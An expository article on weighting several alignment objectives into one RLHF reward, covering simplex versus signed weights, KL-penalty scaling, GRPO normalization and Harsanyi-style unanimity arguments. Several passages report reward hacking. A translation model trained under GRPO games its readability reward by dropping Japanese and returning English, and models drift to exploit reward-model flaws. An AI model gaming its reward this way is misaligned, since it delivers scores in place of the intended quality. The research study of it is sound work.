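# Convex and unconstrained combinations of alignment objectives, and the biases they inherit

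## Objectives, weights and four kinds of weighted sum

Companies that train AI assistants want them to be helpful, avoid causing harm, get facts right and answer concisely. Each of these can serve as an objective, meaning a function that scores a response or an outcome on one consideration. The usual training algorithms adjust a model to increase a single number, so developers have to combine the scores. They usually do this by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results.

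Many methods require every weight to be zero or positive and the weights to sum to one, which makes the total a weighted average of the objectives, or a convex combination. Other methods drop one or both requirements. Dropping the first allows negative weights, so a high score on some objective can count against a response. When no weight is negative, the requirement that they sum to one only sets the scale of the total, but the ban on negative weights limits which rankings of responses the total can produce.

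### From comparisons to a score

A program can compute some objectives directly, such as the length of a response. It cannot do that for helpfulness, so developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which starts from a language model and adds a small layer that outputs one score. The training data are comparisons in which people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.

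The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of such choices, links the comparisons to the scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score and close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher.

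The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, and the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. The gap between two scores is the log-odds of the preference. An objective on which people nearly always agree will therefore tend to have large gaps, and a contested one small gaps, before anyone has chosen a weight.

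### One target from several scores

With objectives $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the combined reward is

$$r_w(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y).$$

This step is called linear scalarization. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the "reward" in many deployed systems is a combination of this kind, over criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness and style. Linear scalarization requires no change to the training algorithm. The average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, so training on several objectives with fixed weights is ordinary reinforcement learning on the single reward $r_w$. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states this equivalence for weights on the simplex.

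Weights can also be applied outside the reward. Besides fine-tuning on the weighted reward, *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) lists interpolating the parameters of trained models and steering the choice of words while the model writes. The arithmetic is different in these cases, because the weights multiply parameters in the first and act on output probabilities in the second.

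A small invented example makes the sums concrete. Suppose two reward models both respond to the true quality $q$ of an answer, and both also respond to its length $\ell$, measured in hundreds of words:

$$r_1 = q + 2\ell, \qquad r_2 = q + \ell.$$

A short answer has $q = 3$ and $\ell = 1$, and a padded answer has $q = 2$ and $\ell = 3$. The short answer is better, but it scores lower on both $r_1$ (5 against 8) and $r_2$ (4 against 5). With equal weights of one half, the totals are 4.5 and 6.5, so the padded answer wins. With weights of −1 on $r_1$ and 2 on $r_2$, the totals are 3 and 2, so the short answer wins.

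### Four sets of weights

Two separate restrictions can apply to the weights, one on their signs and one on their sum. Imposing or dropping each gives four sets. The last two columns show the totals for the short and the padded answer.

| Set of weights | Sign of each weight | Sum | Example $(w_1, w_2)$ | Short | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | zero or positive | one | (0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 6.5 |
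| Non-negative | zero or positive | any | (1, 3) | 17 | 23 |
| Signed, sum one | any | one | (−1, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| Unconstrained | any | any | (1, −1) | 1 | 3 |

(The last row is there partly as a warning. A negative weight does not favour the short answer automatically; it has to sit on the right objective.)

All of these sets, or close variants of them, are used in practice. Kim and colleagues define a preference as a point on the simplex, as do Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) in *LoRe*. *LoRe* learns a small set of shared reward functions, then estimates each new user's weights over them from a handful of comparisons. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, search for weights in a box with no negative values, assuming the designer has defined every measured quantity so that more is better. For tasks that need negative weights, they recommend a box running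 from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, allow negative weights by default. Their users can ask for a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, and the squares of the weights must sum to one.

The overall size of the weights does not affect how responses are ranked, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every total by that number. Shi and Knox put this geometrically, saying that only the direction of the weight vector matters. Any non-negative weights that are not all zero can therefore be divided by their sum to reach the simplex without changing the ranking. For example, the weights (1, 3) become (0.25, 0.75), and the totals fall from 17 and 23 to 4.25 and 5.75. The simplex and the non-negative set thus produce the same rankings, except when all weights are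 zero and every response ties.

The sum matters more with signed weights, because positive rescaling cannot change its sign. The weights (0.8, −0.6) sum to 0.2, so multiplying by five gives (4, −3), which sums to one and produces the same ranking. But (1, −1) sums to zero, and no rescaling can change that. The weights (1, −2) sum to −1, so only multiplying by −1 makes them sum to one, and that reverses the ranking. Requiring signed weights to sum to one therefore rules out the half of all directions with a negative sum, as well as those that sum to zero.

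### What the size of the weights does under a KL penalty

Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for the model's distance from a reference model, most often the model as it stood before this stage of training. They do this because a model that drifts too far starts to exploit flaws in the reward model or to produce nonsense. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and a number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert calls this penalty the most popular form of regularization, used in most implementations as of 2026.

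For one prompt, training then looks for the distribution $\pi$ over responses that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization of

$$\sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The expression in the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, makes it a proper probability distribution and changes the whole quantity only by the constant $\log Z$. What is left is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two coincide. The solution is

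$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

When the weighted sum $r_w$ replaces $r$, multiplying all the weights by $c$ changes the exponent to $c\, r_w(y)/\beta = r_w(y)/(\beta/c)$, so doubling the weights has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Adding a constant to the reward has no effect, because the constant also appears in $Z$ and cancels.

Training shifts the log-odds between two responses by their reward difference divided by $\beta$, a relation that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes out. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce the short and the padded answer, and $\beta = 1$. With equal weights of one half, the padded answer's reward is 2 points higher, so after ideal training it is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the short one. Weights of (1, 1) double the reward difference to 4, which makes the padded answer about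 55 times as likely. Keeping the weights at one half and setting $\beta = 0.5$ produces the same ratio.

On the simplex, fixing the sum at one removes a redundant parameter, so the weights mainly set the mix and $\beta$ sets the strength. The weights still have some effect on strength, since putting all the weight on $r_1$ gives a gap of 3 and putting it all on $r_2$ gives a gap of 1. But the total is an average, so the gap between two responses can never exceed the largest gap on any single objective. Signed weights have no such limit, even when they sum to one. The weights (−10, 11) put the short answer 19 points ahead, which at $\beta = 1$ shifts the odds by a factor of more than 100 million. A comparison of simplex and signed weights at the same $\beta$ is therefore probably also a comparison of two different strengths of training.

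The equivalence concerns the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that nobody can compute the objective exactly because there are too many possible prompts and responses. Training procedures with the same exact optimum can also give different results in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that training $k$ times in a row, with each result as the next reference model, has the same solution as a single run with $\beta/k$. In its experiments, the reward model's scores matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with the repeated runs than with the lower $\beta$.

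The effect of scale shows up in practice. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), for example, used a reward with a large magnitude and penalty strengths of 5, 50 and 500, well above the usual range. Some setups hide the effect. Developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) mentions, and this would largely undo a rescaling of the weights. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, removes the scale entirely. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each total, and divides by the group's standard deviation, so any common factor in the weights cancels. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent systems, including DeepSeek-V3.2, leave out the division. The size of the weights matters again in those systems.

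### Why weights need comparable scales

Multiplying every objective by the same positive factor preserves the ranking, but rescaling only one objective can change it. Suppose $r_2$ is recorded on a scale ten times as large, so that the short answer gets 40 and the padded one 50. The weights (−1, 2), which used to put the short answer ahead by 3 to 2, now put it behind by 75 to 92, even though $r_2$ carries the same information. Restoring the old totals requires the weights (−1, 0.2), which sum to −0.8. Whether signed weights sum to one therefore depends on the units of the objectives, but the sign of each weight stays the same under any positive change of units.

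An objective's scale here means how much it varies between the responses being compared. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a formula for how strongly each reward correlates with the training signal in GRPO. For uncorrelated rewards, this correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the signal are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the signal almost entirely reflects the second reward, even though both have a nominal weight of one.

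Ichihara and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Before training, the model's average scores were similar, at 0.65 for accuracy and 0.67 for readability, but in training runs of this kind the readability scores varied more from one response to the next. Under plain GRPO, readability rose to 0.90 and accuracy fell to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters and returned English, one sample of which scored 0.99 for readability. An outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When they divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding, the figure was 68.8%.

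Similar imbalances arise easily. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which one supplies about 91% of the quantity that GRPO uses for normalization. *RVPO* (2026) names response length and raw helpfulness scores as typical causes, because their ranges can be very wide or unbounded.

The standard remedy is to equalize the spreads before choosing weights. For example, *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) weights each reward by one over its standard deviation, doubles the weight of the reward that matters most, and divides the weights by their total so that they sum to one. But when a reward barely varies, much of the remaining variation may be noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument about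 the combined score in GRPO, and reports better quality and more diversity without the division when a Bradley-Terry reward model supplied the score. The same presumably applies to each objective separately.

Even when objectives are on the same scale, their weights predict a model's behaviour poorly. Kim and colleagues describe a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness and picks the weights (0.75, 0.25), but gets a model that doesn't behave as intended. One reason is that some objectives are easier to improve than others. Liu and colleagues standardized each reward separately and still found that training often favoured the easy objective, whatever the weights. Larger differences between the weights helped only sometimes. Granting the easy reward only when the hard one had passed a threshold worked better, and adjusting the weights then had more of the intended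 effect.

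## What non-negative weights cannot express

In the running example, the padded answer leads the short one by 3 points on $r_1$ and by 1 point on $r_2$. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, where $0 \le w \le 1$, its total lead is $3w + (1-w) = 1 + 2w$, which is at least 1. No choice of $w$ therefore ranks the short answer first, even though it is the better answer.

The same thing happens with any number of objectives. Suppose response $A$ scores at least as high as response $B$ on every one of them. Then

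$$r_w(A) - r_w(B) = \sum_i w_i\,\big(r_i(A) - r_i(B)\big) \ge 0,$$

because each term multiplies two numbers that are zero or positive. If $A$ is strictly ahead on some objective with a positive weight, its total is strictly higher. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one, calls this property unanimity or Pareto optimality. The proof depends on the signs of the weights and makes no use of their sum.

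Other ways of combining preferences do not guarantee unanimity. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats fitting a reward model to many people's comparisons as a kind of voting, and shows that the Bradley-Terry model and broad generalizations of it fail basic axioms. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes how, when the "voters" are principles such as helpfulness, a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward. This can happen because the fitting procedure minimizes a loss over pooled comparisons rather than adding up the principles' scores. The paper recovers unanimity for linear reward models in an idealized setting where the comparisons point uniformly in all directions and have equal length.

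### The converse, and a picture of it

Non-negative weights guarantee unanimity. The converse holds when the objectives can rise and fall in any proportion from one response to another. For each objective $r_i$, some pair of responses then differs on $r_i$ alone. Unanimity requires that the response with the higher $r_i$ doesn't get the lower combined score, so $w_i$ cannot be negative.

Without the condition, a negative weight may do no visible harm. The weights (1, −1) give the short answer a total of 1 and the padded answer a total of 3. Both reward models also prefer the padded answer, so the weights obey unanimity on this pair. A third answer, of quality 4 and only fifty words long, scores 5 on $r_1$ and 4.5 on $r_2$. It ties with the short answer on $r_1$ and beats it on $r_2$, but the weights rank it lower, with a total of 0.5 against 1.

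The example can also be drawn in a plane, with quality on the horizontal axis and length on the vertical axis. The objective $r_1 = q + 2\ell$ is the arrow (1, 2), and $r_2 = q + \ell$ is the arrow (1, 1). Non-negative weights can produce only the arrows in the wedge between these two, which is about 18 degrees wide. Quality alone is the arrow (1, 0), which is outside the wedge. Signed weights can produce it, because $2r_2 - r_1 = q$. This is why the weights (−1, 2) gave totals of 3 and 2, the true qualities of the two answers.

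Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, covers the general case. In the plane, it states that any arrow either lies in the wedge or lies strictly on one side of a line through the origin, with the wedge on the other side, possibly touching the line. Going from the short answer to the padded one is a step of (−1, 2), or one point less quality and two hundred more words. This step raises $r_1$ by 3 and $r_2$ by 1 but lowers quality by 1, so the line at right angles to it separates quality from the wedge. In terms of rewards, either a target is a non-negative combination of the objectives, or some possible step from one answer to another lowers the target without lowering any objective.

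Economists get the full range of comparisons by allowing lotteries. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) assumes that any two alternatives can be mixed and that the utility of a mixture is the corresponding average of their utilities. A combined utility then obeys unanimity exactly when it equals a weighted sum of the individual utilities with non-negative weights, plus a constant (a version of Harsanyi's 1955 theorem). A language model fits this description quite well, because it is a lottery over responses and its expected score on each objective is an average. With two objectives, mixtures of three responses can differ in every direction if the responses' score pairs don't lie on one line.

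Nascimento also proves, under some continuity conditions, that the distance from a combined utility to the nearest non-negative combination is half the largest violation of unanimity. If the target is true quality and mixtures of the short and padded answers are allowed, the largest violation is 1, because the short answer is one point higher in quality but both reward models score the padded answer higher. The nearest non-negative combination is therefore off by half a point. It gives both reward models zero weight and assigns every mixture a score of 2.5. Any positive weight on either model would make the approximation worse.

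### Ignoring and penalizing

The lowest weight on the simplex is zero, which removes an objective from the total. A higher score on an objective can therefore never lower a response's total.

When a model is trained to the optimum under a KL penalty, two responses with the same total reward keep the odds they had under the reference model. Suppose verbosity has a weight of zero, and a long and a short response tie on everything else. If the reference model produces the long one three times as often, so will the trained model. With a weight of −1, $\beta = 1$ and a verbosity score 2 points higher for the long response, training would multiply those odds by $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, making the short response about two and a half times as likely as the long one.

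(The KL penalty has a minus sign too, but it isn't one of the weighted objectives. Kim and colleagues, for example, put simplex weights on the rewards and subtract the penalty outside the sum. It also tends to preserve any verbose habits of the reference model.)

### Weights that change with the prompt

A more flexible design lets the weights depend on the prompt. A small network, the gate, computes a number $g_i(x)$ for each objective from the prompt $x$, and a softmax turns these numbers into weights:

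$$w_i(x) = \frac{e^{g_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{g_j(x)}}.$$

The gate might put most of the weight on safety for a question about drug doses and most of it on correctness for an arithmetic problem. But for any given prompt, the weights are the same for every response, and they are positive and sum to one, so the unanimity proof applies to any two responses to that prompt. Varying the weights between prompts doesn't change this, because a response is only compared with other responses to the same prompt. A softmax is in one way more restrictive than the simplex, since its weights are never exactly zero and so it cannot remove an objective completely.

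Making the objectives themselves depend on the prompt gives more freedom. In PAL-B, described by Bose and colleagues, a learned function of the prompt determines the basis scores, and each user has fixed simplex weights over them. The same basis function could reward formal language for one prompt and casual language for another. Within a single prompt, though, if every basis function scores one response above another, every user's reward still does too.

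The proof does not apply to a gate that also takes the response as an input, because the two responses can get different weights. Suppose $A$ scores 5 and 1 on two objectives and $B$ scores 6 and 2. If the gate puts all the weight on the first objective for $A$ and all of it on the second for $B$, $A$ wins by 5 to 2 despite scoring lower on both. Such a gate can express a penalty, but it can also reverse a unanimous ranking that the developer wanted to keep.

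### Users who want opposite things

In personalized reward models such as *LoRe*, each user has their own weights. With one basis objective, the only weight the simplex allows is 1, so every user gets the same reward.

If the weights don't have to sum to one, one user can have a weight of 0.5 and another a weight of 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first user then prefers a response that scores one point higher 62% of the time, and the second 95% of the time. The second user follows the ranking more consistently, but both follow the same ranking, and only a negative weight can reverse it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about *LoRe*. With one basis objective, *LoRe*'s predictions were at chance (51%) on the paper's synthetic users, compared with 89% for signed weights.

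Adding basis objectives relaxes the restriction but does not remove it. If all of them favour one response over another, the model cannot represent a user with the opposite preference. Two users with rewards $\sum_i a_i r_i$ and $\sum_i b_i r_i$, where all weights are non-negative, can have exactly opposite rewards only if $\sum_i (a_i + b_i)\, r_i$ is constant across responses. This requires basis objectives that cancel each other out.

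Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A single shared reward averages the two preferences and scores both responses about equally. Their method represents users and basis styles, such as conciseness, formality or empathy, as probability distributions in a common space. A softmax gives more weight to the styles closer to the user. A user who dislikes formal prose would presumably end up far from the formality style, with a weight near zero, but a user who doesn't care about formality could get the same weight. To tell them apart, the system needs another basis objective that rewards casual prose. It may well learn one, because the basis objectives come from the data, but a developer with a fixed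 list of named objectives has to add it by hand.

### Adding the negated objective

The standard repair is to put $-r_i$ on the list next to $r_i$. Give them weights $a_i$ and $b_i$, all non-negative and together summing to one. The net weight on $r_i$ is $s_i = a_i - b_i$, and since $|a_i - b_i| \le a_i + b_i$,

$$\sum_i |s_i| \le 1.$$

Every set of signed weights $s_i$ that satisfies this inequality is also reachable. A positive $s_i$ becomes the weight on $r_i$, and a negative $s_i$ becomes a weight of $|s_i|$ on $-r_i$. If these weights sum to less than one, splitting the remainder equally between $r_1$ and $-r_1$ brings the total to one without changing the combination. Convex combinations of the objectives and their negations are therefore exactly the signed combinations whose absolute weights sum to at most one. For two objectives, these signed weights fill a diamond around the origin,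 and the original simplex is one of its four edges.

The weights (−1, 2) lie outside the diamond, since their absolute values sum to 3. Dividing by 3 gives one third on $-r_1$ and two thirds on $r_2$, and the totals for the short and the padded answer become 1 and about 0.67. The short answer still scores higher, as it should, but its lead shrinks to a third, so $\beta$ must also be divided by 3 to keep the strength of training the same.

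The unanimity theorem still applies to the longer list, but it no longer rules anything out. A response that scores higher than another on $r_1$ scores lower on $-r_1$, so one response can score at least as high as another on every objective only if the two tie on all of them. Nascimento uses this step to get from non-negative to signed weights. Adding $-u$ for every utility $u$ reduces unanimity to a weaker condition, that the combined utility ranks two options equally whenever every individual utility does, and that condition allows weights of either sign.

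The list can also already include an objective's opposite. In one of Nascimento's examples, two people have the utilities $x_1$ and $1 - x_1$. A weight of −1 on the first is the same as a weight of 1 on the second, apart from a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. For the same reason, a developer with a toxicity score between 0 and 1 can use one minus the score as the negated objective.

### Why one extra objective can be enough

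Doubling the list is unnecessary. With $K$ independent objectives, it is enough to add the negated sum $-(r_1 + \dots + r_K)$. To reach a target with signed weights $t_1, \dots, t_K$, let $m$ be the absolute value of the most negative weight, or zero if there is none. Put weight $t_i + m$ on each $r_i$ and weight $m$ on the negated sum. No weight is negative, and the negated sum cancels the extra $m$ on each objective. For the target (−1, 2), $m$ is 1 and the weights are 0, 3 and 1. The combination is $3r_2 - (r_1 + r_2) = 2r_2 - r_1$, which is quality again. Dividing the weights by 4 puts them on the simplex.

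If three arrows in the plane are 120 degrees apart, every direction lies between two neighbouring arrows or along one of them, so some combination of those two with non-negative weights points in that direction.

Reaching every direction with non-negative weights takes at least $K+1$ objectives. If $K$ objectives are linearly dependent, they miss some directions whatever the weights. If they are independent, the only way to write $-r_1$ is with a weight of −1 on $r_1$, which non-negative weights rule out. Hare and Jarry-Bolduc (2020), in *A Deterministic Algorithm to Compute the Cosine Measure*, trace this minimum to work by Davis in 1954. They also show that if a set reaches every direction and needs all its members to do so, it has at most $2K$ members. Sets of that size always consist of $K$ opposite pairs, such as $K$ independent objectives and their negations.

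*On the Computation of Cosine Measures in High Dimensions* (Hare and Sun, 2025) gives a test for whether a list of objectives can reach every direction with non-negative weights. The objectives must span the space when weights can be negative, and some combination with strictly positive weights must cancel to zero, which is the same kind of cancellation that opposed users need.

On the simplex, the shorter list reaches some directions only weakly. If each objective is an arrow of length 1, every direction has a closest arrow, and the smallest cosine of the angle between a direction and its closest arrow is called the cosine measure. The term comes from research on derivative-free search algorithms. The measure is also the length of the strongest combined reward that the simplex allows in the worst direction. According to Hare and Sun, it is at most $1/K$ for $K+1$ arrows and at most $1/\sqrt{K}$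 for $2K$. For $K=10$, these limits are 0.10 and about 0.32, and ten perpendicular objectives plus their negated sum (also scaled to length 1) reach only about 0.08. In the worst direction, training at the strength of a single objective would need a $\beta$ at least ten times smaller with eleven objectives, and about three times smaller with ten well-spread opposite pairs.

The negated sum is also harder to interpret than opposite pairs. A weight on it penalizes every objective at once, so the effective weight on helpfulness, for example, is its own weight minus the weight on the negated sum.

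### The choice of list

What the simplex can express depends heavily on which objectives are listed. No convex combination of helpfulness and verbosity directly rewards shorter answers, and if brevity replaces verbosity, none directly rewards longer ones. Under signed weights the two lists are interchangeable, since brevity is verbosity with the sign reversed. In the running example, adding brevity ($-\ell$) to the two reward models makes it possible to recover quality on the simplex, with weights of one half each on $r_2$ and brevity.

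A designer who uses the simplex therefore has to decide in advance whether each objective should count for or against a response. Shi and Knox's assumption that more of every measured quantity is better already makes this decision. The assumption is reasonable for quantities such as money or travel time, where the direction is rarely in doubt, but much less safe for a reward model with unnoticed flaws. If a developer fits non-negative weights to data, an objective that should count against a response can get a weight of zero, the same weight an irrelevant objective would get. Listing each objective with its negation avoids having to guess the direction, but makes the list longer.

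### Which limits come from the sign and which from the sum

All the limits on rankings in this section come from the ban on negative weights, since the sum of non-negative weights only sets the scale of the combined objective and doesn't affect rankings.

In *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) represent each expert's ranking as a direction. They require that when two groups of experts both rank one option above another, the merged group does too. Using Farkas' lemma, they prove that this holds exactly when the merged direction is a weighted average of the two groups' directions. They first rescale all the directions to give the value 1 to a common reference, so that the result is an average instead of a sum with an arbitrary scale. Rescaling doesn't change the rankings, but it assumes what they call minimal agreement, which rules out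 experts with exactly opposite rankings.

Quality can serve as that reference in the running example, because both reward models rise by one point when quality does. Any weights that sum to one preserve this, and the total is

$$w_1 r_1 + (1 - w_1)\, r_2 = q + (1 + w_1)\,\ell.$$

Suppose the two rewards are $r_1 = q + 2\ell$ and $r_2 = q + \ell$, where $q$ is quality and $\ell$ is length. If the weights sum to one, the combined reward is $q + (1 + w_1)\ell$. Non-negative weights keep the length coefficient between 1 and 2, so every combination rewards padding. If negative weights are allowed, the length coefficient can take any value. Setting $w_1 = -1$ removes length from the total, and $w_1 = -3$ gives $q - 2\ell$, which penalizes length. A penalty on length alone, $r_2 - r_1 = -\ell$, is still impossible because its weights sum to zero.

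## Unanimity and the case for and against negative weights

In the running example, the weights (−1, 2) recover the true quality of an answer, but this requires ranking the short answer first when both reward models score the padded one higher. Whether a developer should accept this depends on how much a unanimous ranking should count. Welfare economists have argued about that question since the 1950s, with people's utilities in place of reward models.

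### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) argued for adding up individual utilities. He assumed that each person $i$ ranks lotteries with known probabilities by the expected value of a utility function $U_i$, and that society ranks them by the expected value of its own utility function $U$. He also assumed Pareto indifference, which means that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too. His theorem states that $U$ must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

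Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove it using two people, Ann and Bob, who each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Society's utility runs from 0 when both get coconuts to 1 when both get bananas. Let $w$ be society's utility when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and $v$ its utility when Bob gets the banana and Ann the coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is $a$, which means she is indifferent between the apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry is $s$.

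Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. Both are indifferent, so society must be too. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth $aw$ to society, because Ann would accept chance $a$ of a banana instead and Bob's coconut doesn't change. By the same reasoning, the strawberry alone is worth $sv$. If $x$ is society's utility when both get their fruit, then

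$$\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12 aw + \tfrac12 sv, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = wa + vs.$$

This is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities. Pareto indifference doesn't restrict the signs of $w$ and $v$. They have to sum to one, because two bananas are worth 1, but $w=-1$ and $v=2$ would satisfy that. Society would then be worse off whenever Ann got a banana instead of a coconut.

Stronger Pareto conditions rule out negative weights. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, summarizes a 1991 theorem by the economist John Weymark that covers three versions of the Pareto condition.

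| Condition | What it requires | Weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society | any sign | (−1, 2) |
| Semistrong Pareto | If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society | zero or positive | (0, 1) |
| Strong Pareto | As above, and if someone also strictly prefers it, so does society | positive | (0.5, 0.5) |

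Semistrong Pareto is the unanimity condition from the previous section. Signed weights are sure to satisfy only Pareto indifference.

The weights are unique, up to a common factor, only if for each person there are two lotteries that this person ranks differently while everyone else is indifferent between them. Otherwise several sets of weights can describe the same social ranking. If Ann and Bob always had identical utilities, for example, the weights (−1, 2) and (0.5, 0.5) would give the same totals, so the negative sign would have no significance.

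According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's 1955 paper used the indifference version and suggested a strong version in a footnote. The original theorem therefore allowed negative weights. Later economists have treated this as a defect. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) list it first among the objections to the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, because with a negative weight one person's gain could lower total welfare. They describe Strong Pareto as the natural cure.

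They also discuss Amartya Sen's objection that the weights depend on the particular utility functions used, much as the weights on reward models depend on their scales. They respond by keeping people's preferences fixed, letting the numerical scales vary, and requiring society's ranking to depend only on the utility numbers attached to each option. A single set of weights must then work for every choice of scales. If swapping two people's numbers also makes no difference to the ranking, all the weights are equal. This only makes sense if a unit of Ann's utility is comparable with a unit of Bob's. Reward models have no such common unit unless a developer creates one, and I see no fairness reason to give two of them equal weights.

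### The preferences Harsanyi left out

In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi argued that social welfare should exclude clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. He reasoned that our obligations to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. The exclusion puts a weight of zero on only the antisocial part of a person's utility, so a sadist's other preferences still count.

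Measured against people's full preferences, it can amount to a negative weight. Suppose Ann's and Bob's own welfare levels are $x_A$ and $x_B$, and each cares twice as much about the other's misfortune as about their own welfare:

$$u_A = x_A - 2x_B, \qquad u_B = x_B - 2x_A.$$

An accident that lowers each person's welfare by one unit raises both utilities by one, so both want it to happen. Without the malicious terms, the total is $x_A + x_B$, which the accident lowers by two. This total equals $-(u_A + u_B)$, the sum of the full utilities with a weight of −1 on each. Harsanyi's exclusion of the malicious terms therefore overrules a unanimous preference, just as the weights (−1, 2) do in the running example.

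One objection to the exclusion is that Harsanyi defined welfare through people's own preferences, so deciding which to discard requires a moral standard from outside those preferences. It is also hard to tell which preferences to exclude, since resentment of a rich neighbour may be envy or a sense of injustice. Some utilitarians would not exclude any. Jeremy Bentham held that even a pleasure of ill will is good in itself, and bad only because of the harm it leads to.

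A developer can more easily justify discarding part of a reward model's score than discarding a person's preferences, because only the person might be wronged. But it is hard to do in practice, because a reward model returns a single number that doesn't separate out the length term. In the running example, the developer can remove that term only by giving one of the models a negative weight.

### Agreement for bad reasons

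Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects to the Pareto principle itself. People can prefer the same option for different reasons and agree only on the conclusion. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that society has no duty to preserve it. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

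Suppose victory in a war is worth 10 to either side and defeat −15, and each side puts its own chance of winning at 80%. Each expects $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 15 = 5$ from war and 0 from peace, so both choose war. But they can't both be right about the odds, and whoever wins, one side gets 10 and the other −15, for a total of −5. An arbiter who averages their beliefs and adds their utilities would therefore choose peace, even though both sides prefer war.

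Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes lotteries with known probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's list of objections to the theorem includes a related proposal, which is to keep the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain and drop it for uncertain prospects.

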